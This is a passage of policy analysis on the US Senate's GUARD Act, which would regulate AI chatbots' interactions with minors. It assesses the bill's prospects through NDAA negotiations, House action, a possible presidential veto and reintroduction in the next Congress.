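Hawley's most recent Senate work on children's online safety has been on matters other than the GUARD Act. On 16 November, he and Durbin introduced a bill to stop companies from forcing claims over online harm to minors into private arbitration. The next day, his subcommittee held a hearing on the gaming platform Roblox.

A separate bill from the two senators, which would make it easier for victims of child sexual exploitation to sue online platforms, is part of a manager's amendment to the Senate's annual defense bill (Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). Congress passes a defense bill almost every year, so senators often try to attach other measures to it. Mollenkamp doesn't mention the GUARD Act among the child-safety measures under discussion.

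Even provisions in the Senate's amendment are not guaranteed to become law. The House's defense bill lacks the provisions on lawsuits, and negotiators had not published a final text by 5 December, according to anoni.net's *The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption* (2026). Negotiators could still add the GUARD Act, but there is no public sign that they plan to.

A separate Senate vote might not be enough for the GUARD Act to become law either. In January 2026, the Senate passed a bill that would let people sue over sexual images of them made with AI, but the House hadn't taken it up by mid-November. Unless the House passed the Senate's text of the GUARD Act unchanged, the two chambers would also have only weeks to settle their differences over its age checks.

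It is also unclear whether President Trump would sign the bill. Levy reports that he has brushed off concerns about AI and warned states not to regulate it. The GUARD Act would regulate AI and leave strict state laws in place, which is hard to reconcile with that warning. However, his December 2025 executive order called for a federal law that would override many state AI rules but spare state child-safety protections. His general opposition to AI regulation is therefore weak evidence that he would veto this bill.

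The GUARD Act will most likely lapse when this Congress ends in January. The 22-0 committee vote shows that it has support in both parties, but it has gone seven months without a floor vote, and less than one month remains. New York's law will take effect two days before this Congress ends, so companies will have to change what their chatbots say to teenagers there whether or not the bill passes.

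Hawley and Blumenthal both have seats in the next Congress and could introduce the bill again. It would get a new number and need another committee vote, which Durbin would not take part in because he is retiring. They could refile the version the committee approved or revise it to clarify whether one sympathetic conversation makes a chatbot a companion.
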